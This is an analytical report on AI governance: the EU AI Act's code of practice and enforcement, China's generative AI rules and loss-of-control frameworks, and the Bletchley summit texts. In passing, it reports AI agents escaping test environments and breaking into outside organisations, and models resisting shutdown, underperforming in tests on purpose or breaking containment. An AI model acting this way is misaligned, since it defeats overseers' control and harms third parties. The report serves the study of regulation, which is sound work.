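The Act states the duties for models in a few pages and leaves the details to a code of practice. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other groups took part in drafting the code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The third chapter covers models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes down in advance which risks it would consider unacceptable and how it will test for them. It must always examine four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also promises to report incidents by set deadlines, including within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

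More than twenty providers had signed the code of practice by July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta must still follow the Act after refusing the code, but it loses a convenient way to prove compliance and can expect more questions. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. These include Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which by then will be three years old and far behind the most advanced models.

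Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following formal European standards would. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it updated in October 2026, only those standards give a company the legal presumption that it complies. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for models.

### What the simplification package delayed

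In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a campaign to simplify EU rules and help European companies compete. The practical reason was that the rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards for them did not exist. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

Talks broke down in the spring of 2026 over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted these products regulated under their own sectors' laws instead of the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The two sides later reached a deal, which The Brussels Times described in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. It delayed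 those rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act still demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only delayed those demands. For people who want protection from a biased recruitment tool, however, sixteen more months without the rules is a substantial loss.

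The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place. As a result, the model rules added in 2023 are in force, while the high-risk rules, which were planned from the beginning, are not. This is partly because the high-risk rules depend on detailed standards for many different products, whereas the model rules concern a few dozen companies and had a finished code of practice.

### Enforcement from August 2026

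The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel in the meantime. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in spring 2026, it briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities, but the Commission had no way to compel it to do so.

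On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power, through its AI Office, to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The British committee that listed ten gaps in November 2026 wanted several of these powers for its own government. The European Commission's press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must address, along with cyber attacks, weapons and threats to fundamental rights.

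It is less certain that the Commission can use the powers well. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By October, critics in Brussels were complaining about the pace and funding of enforcement.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about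 copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can then be fined.

The hardest cases came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

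On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), proceedings could open that month or in January, and officials wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

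The companies have a serious defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can act. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's wording partly supports each side. The exemption covers work on a model before release, so it may not cover tests of a model already on sale. The duty to reduce systemic risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development. But that duty applies to providers of models on the European market, and a court might well decide that it excludes unreleased models. If so, the Act would not cover a model before release, when its developer knows least about what it can do.

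## China: the rules on generative AI and the warnings about loss of control

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. They cover only services offered to the public, much as the EU exempts research before release. Under these rules, a Chinese company can train and test any model without telling the regulator, but before it opens a chatbot to the public, it usually has to show that the chatbot seldom produces banned political content.

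Over the same years, Chinese officials warned more and more explicitly that people could lose control of AI. The warnings appeared in party decisions, diplomatic proposals and technical frameworks. Until 2026, they had little effect on what companies had to do.

### The draft of April 2023 and the final rules

Chinese rules on AI have usually started from a worry about online content. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to officials' alarm at Toutiao, a news app whose software, rather than the party, chose which stories people read. Other groups then added their own concerns. A 2020 magazine article on the dangers scheduling algorithms posed to delivery workers caused a public outcry, and protections for them followed. Technology companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis"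 instead of "deepfakes".

The rules on generative AI went through this process faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and took comments until 10 May. On 10 July, it and six other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures. The table compares the two texts as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

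| Point | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Providers and users must uphold them |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
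| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
| Research and non-public use | The draft applies to research, development and use, and to services for the public | Exempt, if the organisation offers no service to the public |
| Security assessment and registration | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
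| Penalties where no other law sets one | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension; no fines |

No developer could have met the draft's standard of accuracy. A language model produces likely text, some of which is false, and its developers cannot prevent this completely. They also could not vouch for the truth of training data gathered from much of the internet. The final rules require companies to work toward accuracy instead of guaranteeing it, so a company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes gives false answers.

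The final rules removed the three-month deadline for retraining a model, but this is a smaller change than it looks. Companies must stop banned output promptly and report it, which the draft did not require. Inspectors can also require companies to explain their training data and algorithms and to provide technical and data support. The final rules dropped the draft's fines, which were capped at about $14,000, but the regulator can still suspend a service, which matters far more to a large company.

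Specialists disagree about how much the exemption for research changed. *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a workshop report (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), calls the narrower scope the most significant revision, because the draft had covered all uses of generative AI, including research. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) argues that the usual translation of the draft's second article is misleading, and that the draft covered research and development only when they served a product for the public. The Chinese sentence gives this reading some support, because it joins the phrases about development and public service with a comma and has no word for "and". If Sun and Zeng are right, the final text mostly confirmed what the regulator had meant. It still removed a serious doubt about whether the rules applied to laboratories, and to hospitals and factories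 that use AI internally.

The exemption also made China's rules different from American policy that year. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report the training of very large models but left them free to release the models, while China's rules closely controlled release and did not cover training that led to no public service.

### Who wanted the rules eased

Companies objected to the draft in public. Their main complaint was that nobody could guarantee the truth of data from the open internet. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a later article by Sun and Zeng, lists Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among those whose views seem to have influenced the final text, along with research institutes attached to government bodies such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

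The draft would have been hardest on smaller firms. Many of them build on open models that others have trained and modified, often without publishing the training data. Such a firm could not have described or vouched for the data, and might have been unable to retrain the model within three months. Seven Chinese scholars asked for a narrower change, that regulators require a security assessment only from services that could really influence public opinion, and Article 17 of the final rules does almost exactly that.

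The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* also says that consultation with industry probably led to the softer language. Neither account proves this, and the dates suggest that the Cyberspace Administration may have been responding to the party's leaders as much as to Baidu. In late April, while the comment period was open, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of general AI. According to Sun and Zeng, the Cyberspace Administration approved the revised text internally on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed.

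The other ministries had their own reasons to want lighter rules. The state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, which share the job of promoting AI, signed the final text. It added articles on innovation, shared computing power and public training data. American export controls had made advanced chips scarce, so rules that slowed Chinese developers further would have worked against the government's industrial policy. On the day the final rules came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) predicted that the Cyberspace Administration's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, the agency's speciality.

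Companies have made similar complaints since. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates compliance manager Chen He's criticism of later draft rules on AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. Chen He agreed that such products were high-risk but expected AI companies to protest together against the burden.

### Registration and the test questions

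A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public assesses its own service, sends the report to the authorities and registers its algorithm. The rules call this a filing, but in practice it works like a licence. By 4 September 2023, three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed the filing and "received approval" to open their services, according to Sun and Zeng. They add that some of the eleven may not have been obliged to file. Most successful chatbots probably do have to file, because it is hard to argue that a service millions of people ask about the news has no influence on opinion.

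The rules do not specify how to judge whether a model is safe enough. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set this out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 29 February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI helped to draft the document, as did universities and a police research institute, so some companies are tested against requirements they helped to write.

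The committee listed 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial offences, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two kinds of failure, inaccuracy and uselessness, in sensitive services such as medical advice

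The company starts by sampling each source of training data before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collection. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, which it should update every week.

For the finished model, it writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the rest. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400 concern socialist values. The company updates the bank monthly. It then runs the following tests:

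| Test | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of them |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions for each of three methods: people, keywords and classifiers | 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
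| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model can therefore give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. But it has to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot decline anything to do with politics, because the permitted questions include ones about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The chatbot's answers to these questions must not violate core socialist values.

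A provider that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has been through the filing process, which in effect rules out unfiled foreign models. Providers must also suspend a user who enters illegal or unhealthy text three times in a row or five times in a day.

The committee also told companies to watch for long-term risks, in a short passage of general provisions. Companies should be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks corresponds to this passage, so a company can pass every test without asking its model about pathogens.

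A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), replaced the document on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the pass rates, and adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its chapters of requirements no longer contain the passage on deception and weapons. By then a separate framework dealt with such matters, but it has no pass rates.

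It is unclear how strictly companies follow the standards. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates many of these texts, doubts that Chinese developers will always follow the standards when rushing to release new models. In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a shared safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in 2024.

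### From the Politburo to the Third Plenum

Chinese leaders had long asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI before 2023. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thinks they mainly meant national control over the technology. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so only the context shows whether a sentence about *anquan* refers to a model that escapes its developers, a network that hackers break into, or a chatbot that criticises the party.

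The Politburo's statement of April 2023 is also ambiguous. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates its main clause as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence". Calls for an innovation ecosystem and for risk prevention follow. Jiang and Feng, who reported the statement for the South China Morning Post, translated the same term as "artificial general intelligence". The term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the model behind ChatGPT. The statement is good evidence that the leaders wanted China to build large models, but weak evidence that they were thinking about machines as capable as people.

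Beijing's city government soon published plans to carry out the policy. The plans were mostly about growth. Officials called computing power an urgent need and promised to pool and subsidise it. They also wanted independent bodies to evaluate models, and they called for more research on "intent alignment", which means making a model do what its users mean.

On 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, Xi Jinping chaired a party meeting that called for stronger measures against the risks of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) quotes the meeting's call to safeguard "political security", which in party language means above all the party's hold on power. Seven weeks later China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, spoke in terms much closer to the Western debate, telling the Security Council that AI must not become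 a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its controls on chips. This short statement of principles on international rules included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". As Sheehan points out, a government expert committee had used almost the same words in its 2021 ethics code, and they now had the backing of the top leadership. The initiative also supported a new international AI institution within the United Nations and objected to exclusive groups and to technological barriers that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Two weeks after the announcement, China took part in the British summit at Bletchley Park.

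In July 2024, the party addressed the subject for a domestic audience. Its Central Committee promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years to plan economic and social policy. Sheehan gives a more literal translation: "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

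The clause's position in the decision is more informative than its wording. It comes directly after cybersecurity, in a part on public safety that also covers food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity. A separate part covers AI-generated content. Sheehan is therefore confident that *anquan* here does not mean censorship. A specialist interviewed by the China Media Project called it the first direct reference to AI as a matter of public safety in such a high-level document.

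The official commentaries were less clear. An explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but none of the dangers usually associated with frontier AI. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, published a more specific article on the need for research into keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. The leaders had decided that AI could cause something like a disaster, but they had not said publicly what kind.

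### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

In September 2024, TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework, written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It was the first Chinese government document with an explicit scenario for loss of control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026), the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

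The 2021 code and the 2023 initiative had set human control as a goal without explaining how people might lose it. The framework explained how, in terms a Western safety researcher would recognise. But it was guidance, and its phrase "cannot rule out" is a modest claim. The British government's science office had used nearly the same wording a year earlier.

The second edition, in September 2025, went further in three ways:

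- **The scenario.** An AI's intelligence might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. A sudden leap would leave officials little time to react.
- **The principles.** The drafters added "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that this was meant to guard against threats to human survival.
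- **Weapons.** They warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might obtain through AI systems that search documents for their answers. One remedy was to keep sensitive material out of training data.

The Carnegie Endowment's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the passage on weapons as perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives models such knowledge. It also finds growing concern about the misuse of open-source models, an awkward subject for China because its companies publish many of the world's most capable open models.

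Sheehan and Singer describe the framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, and note that it keeps the party's usual focus on content. It is therefore a better guide to what officials read than to what they have decided. It still has some authority, because the committee behind it also writes the standards that companies use to register.

A third edition followed in September 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes its passage on self-improving AI, whose speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control". The drafters listed disobedience and deception among the risks of models. They also covered industry reports that existing systems had resisted being shut down, deliberately done badly in tests or broken out of containment, whereas in 2024 the committee had imagined a future AI.

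### Policy in 2026

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which were already on sale. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. According to The Straits Times, developers must become better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over what an agent decides on its own.

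This danger is more ordinary than the one in the frameworks. An agent that deletes a company's records because it misinterpreted an instruction is out of control in the operational sense, but it does not threaten human survival. The precautions overlap, though, because a developer that can quickly stop an agent that is making a mistake has a better chance of stopping a dangerous one. The guidelines' main weakness is that they have less force than the Interim Measures and, as far as the report shows, set no tests or pass rates.

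The most prominent treatment of the subject came from Xi on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI was advancing at a staggering speed, so governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. States use the same tools against floods and epidemics, and the Third Plenum had placed AI among dangers of that kind. Xi also called for a global governance framework based on consensus.

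The risk extended beyond American companies. In August researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got round the restrictions of their test environment.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, emphasised other risks in an article published that September in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen warned that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, directly threatening the country's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also listed as problems cyberattacks, foreign spies who collect data with AI, Chinese users who give sensitive files to foreign chatbots, the use of algorithms in war, and other countries' restrictions on technology. China Daily's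 account does not mention AI escaping human control.

Chen saw danger in frontier models, but mainly foreign ones. The Straits Times reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. American officials had the same fear of Mythos. Chen's proposals included a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and more research on chips.

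### What the warnings are evidence of

Chinese officials may warn about AI because they fear what it could do, because they want to control what people read and write, or because they want relief from American export controls and a say in global rules. Officials probably have all three motives, but the motives explain different documents.

The party's wish to control content best explains the binding rules. Zou and Zhang, legal and media scholars in Sydney and Beijing, find that the Interim Measures deal particularly with the safety of information content. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise think the party regards unapproved content on a large scale as the greatest threat from generative AI. They add that the party was willing to relax its own security rules to stay competitive, as the changes to the draft show. But the wish to control content does not explain why the frameworks include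 scenarios about AI that copies itself. The party had censored the internet for decades without such scenarios and did not need them to justify censoring chatbots.

China's diplomatic interests best explain the Global AI Governance Initiative. Its timing, its objection to technological barriers and its preference for the United Nations, where the United States has less influence than among its allies, all served those interests. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, so they had reason to endorse the Bletchley Declaration whether or not they shared the concerns expressed in it. The specialist interviewed by the China Media Project thought leaders had come to see AI governance as a matter of national power and geopolitical position. China has also supported human control of AI without supporting a slowdown in its development. In September 2026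 the Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call for a slower pace as a Cold War tactic.

However, diplomacy cannot easily explain a warning about deceptive AI in a technical document for Chinese companies, or a clause on AI in a party plan for domestic policy, since neither was likely to help China obtain chips.

The best evidence that the concern is real is that influential scientists share it. According to Sheehan, senior academics have more say over policy in China than in the United States, and company executives have less. Gao Wen, who had taught the Politburo about AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself would by default bring catastrophe. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, signed a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction. He later became one of the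 leaders of China's AI safety association.

Such evidence calls for some caution. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, and left out statements that suggest otherwise. Chinese scientists also disagree with one another. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety, while Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party slogan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", meaning that falling behind the United States is a greater threat than any danger from the technology.

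A stricter test of the government's concern is whether it has made its own companies give anything up. By that test the concern is still weak, because no published Chinese rule on weapons or loss of control has forced a developer to delay or withhold a model. But Britain would fail the test too, and few people think that British ministers invented their worries. A government can believe a warning and still not want to accept the disadvantages of acting on it alone. China's leaders have another reason to hesitate, since their developers are already short of chips.

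### The general AI law

A general AI law could turn the warnings into duties. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it was working towards one, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model draft. In October 2024 Chun and colleagues still thought the outcome uncertain, and the State Council left the law out of its legislative plan for 2025. One obstacle may be that several ministries want to lead on AI, and passing a general law would mean choosing between them. The Cyberspace Administration can also issue narrow rules within months and soften them when companies complain.

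In April 2025 Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. The official account, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about self-reliance and practical uses of AI, but Xi also asked for new laws and for monitoring of the technology's risks. In August 2026, after more than three years, China was still researching broader legislation. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that month that China was speeding up the research.

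The law's scope would matter more than its date. In his September article, Chen Yixin asked for faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as use. According to Sun and Zeng, the academy's model draft also seems to cover more than services for the public. Such a law could end the exemption that laboratories have had since August 2023 and give Chinese regulators a reason to examine a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

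## The Bletchley Declaration and the summits that followed

On 1 November 2023 the United States, China, the European Union and Britain endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a sentence about AI's potential to do catastrophic harm. The declaration had no legal force, so it was weaker than the American executive order issued two days earlier or the EU law then under negotiation. But governments' positions are easier to compare in a shared text than in their own documents, which differ in purpose and audience. Governments met again in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and wrote a new text each time, so it is possible to follow the wording from one summit to the next.

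### How the summit came about

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit while visiting Washington on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. Officials had less than five months to prepare. They chose Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Officials kept the agenda narrow, focusing on two dangers: the misuse of powerful models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over them.

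The organisers said in September that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or the automation of jobs, but thought that existing international bodies were better placed to deal with them. This was reasonable, since the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had adopted principles on AI in 2019, and the Council of Europe was drafting a treaty on AI and human rights. No comparable meeting of governments had yet dealt with the most capable models. The narrow agenda also suited a varied group of governments, since those that disagree about censorship can still agree that terrorists should not get help with pathogens.

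China's invitation was the most disputed. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in October asking him to withdraw it, because Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field. Sunak said in his Royal Society speech that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

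China's rules on chatbots show that Truss was right about state control. But this did not answer Cleverly, because a dangerous model threatens Britain just as much if a Chinese company built it. The organisers compromised. A Chinese vice-minister attended the first day, when the whole group discussed the risks, but Sunak limited the second day's session on testing to a smaller group of friendly governments and companies.

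### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories first described the benefits of AI, then its risks in daily life, in areas such as housing, jobs, health and justice. They said that matters including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and deceptive content needed attention, and called all of them "critically important".

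The Bletchley Declaration then described two sources of danger from frontier AI, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expressed most concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but gave no probability or date for it and did not mention extinction, weapons or the military use of AI. The reason it gave for concern was that nobody fully understood what the models could do, so their abilities were hard to predict.

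The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies in response, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged these developers to be open about how they measured and reduced dangerous capabilities.

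The signatories did not promise to pass any law or to limit the training of any model. They also did not say what level of risk would be too high, require companies to report anything, or appoint anyone to check on progress. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the declaration called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. This overstates the commitment, because the signatories made developers responsible for safety, "including through systems for safety testing", without saying that anyone else should do the tests.

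The declaration had something for every government. Sunak's ministers got the phrase "pro-innovation", which they had put in the title of their white paper. The EU, which was then finishing a law based on levels of risk, got a reference to "classifications and categorisations of risk". Repeated mentions of national circumstances reassured governments that feared outside interference. The declaration is good evidence that the signatories accepted the possibility of catastrophe, but very weak evidence of what they would do about it, because a government could sign without changing any existing policy.

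### The testing agreement

On 2 November a smaller group reached a separate agreement, which the press often confused with the declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records it in the form of a statement by the chair. Ten countries and the EU took part:

- Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States
- among companies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI

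China was not among them. It had therefore joined a warning about frontier models but not a plan to examine them.

The governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be on sale, if they could do so safely. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, which was to be ready in time for the next generation of models. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their own models' safety.

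The move was real but small. The deal was not legally binding, as Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* notes. The statement also set no date for handing over a model and did not define access, which could mean anything from a few days with a chatbot to an inspection of the weights. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to give the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the science department replied that the newest set spoke for itself (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

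The agreement did not restrain governments much either. France, Germany and Italy took part in it a week before they came out against binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act. The two positions are compatible, since testing can be voluntary.

### The Hiroshima Process

The G7, a smaller group, was working on the same subject. Its leaders had started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in that city in May 2023, when Japan held the chair. *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Crouse, 2023) lists the members as Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, as well as the EU. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and said they looked forward to the British summit. President Biden signed his executive order the same day.

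The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the same eleven headings as the principles but adds detail on what developers should do. It says they should test models at several points before and after release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should also publish a report on each significant new model, share information about incidents, protect model weights against theft and insider threats, and mark AI-generated content where technically possible.

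The code is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about which dangers tests should cover. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes bias, loss of privacy and threats to democratic values. Another item is the risk of a "chain reaction" of harm that could affect an entire city, though the code does not use the word "catastrophic".

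The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers is voluntary, and jurisdictions may implement it in their own ways. The G7 promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations followed it. In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting scheme for this, in which companies answer a questionnaire about their own practices. The scheme adds some transparency but still depends on companies' own accounts.

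The non-binding introductory notes to the EU's AI Act borrow from both the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima code. They repeat the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment almost word for word, and they use the Hiroshima code's language on self-copying models and on a chain reaction affecting a city. EU officials had taken part in both processes and already had agreed wording to use when they needed to explain systemic risk.

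### The criticisms of Bletchley

On 30 October more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, published an open letter to Sunak that called the summit a missed opportunity. They objected that the event was closed, dominated by large technology companies and too focused on speculative, remote dangers. They also said that people already affected by AI, such as those dismissed from jobs or refused credit by an algorithm, had hardly any say.

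The organisers replied that many kinds of people attended. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the first day's roundtables, lists civil society and academia among the participants. The guest list partly supports the organisers' reply, since it included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work largely on present harms. But the second day's statement on testing names only governments and companies, so civil society groups had no part in the agreement on who would examine the models.

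The organisers answered the criticism that the summit focused on speculative harm with their argument about a division of labour, and they could point to the declaration's passage on bias, privacy and rights. The wider dispute over present and future harms continued long after the summit. The hardest criticism to answer was that the declaration imposed no obligations. Sunak thought governments had to understand the risks before they wrote laws, and shared understanding is the first task set out in the declaration. It is also doubtful that China and the United States would both have signed anything stricter. But if Bletchley was only a first step, later summits should have gone further.

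### The texts compared

| Summit | Main text | Signatories | Wording on severe risk | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Build shared scientific understanding; develop national policies; meet again |
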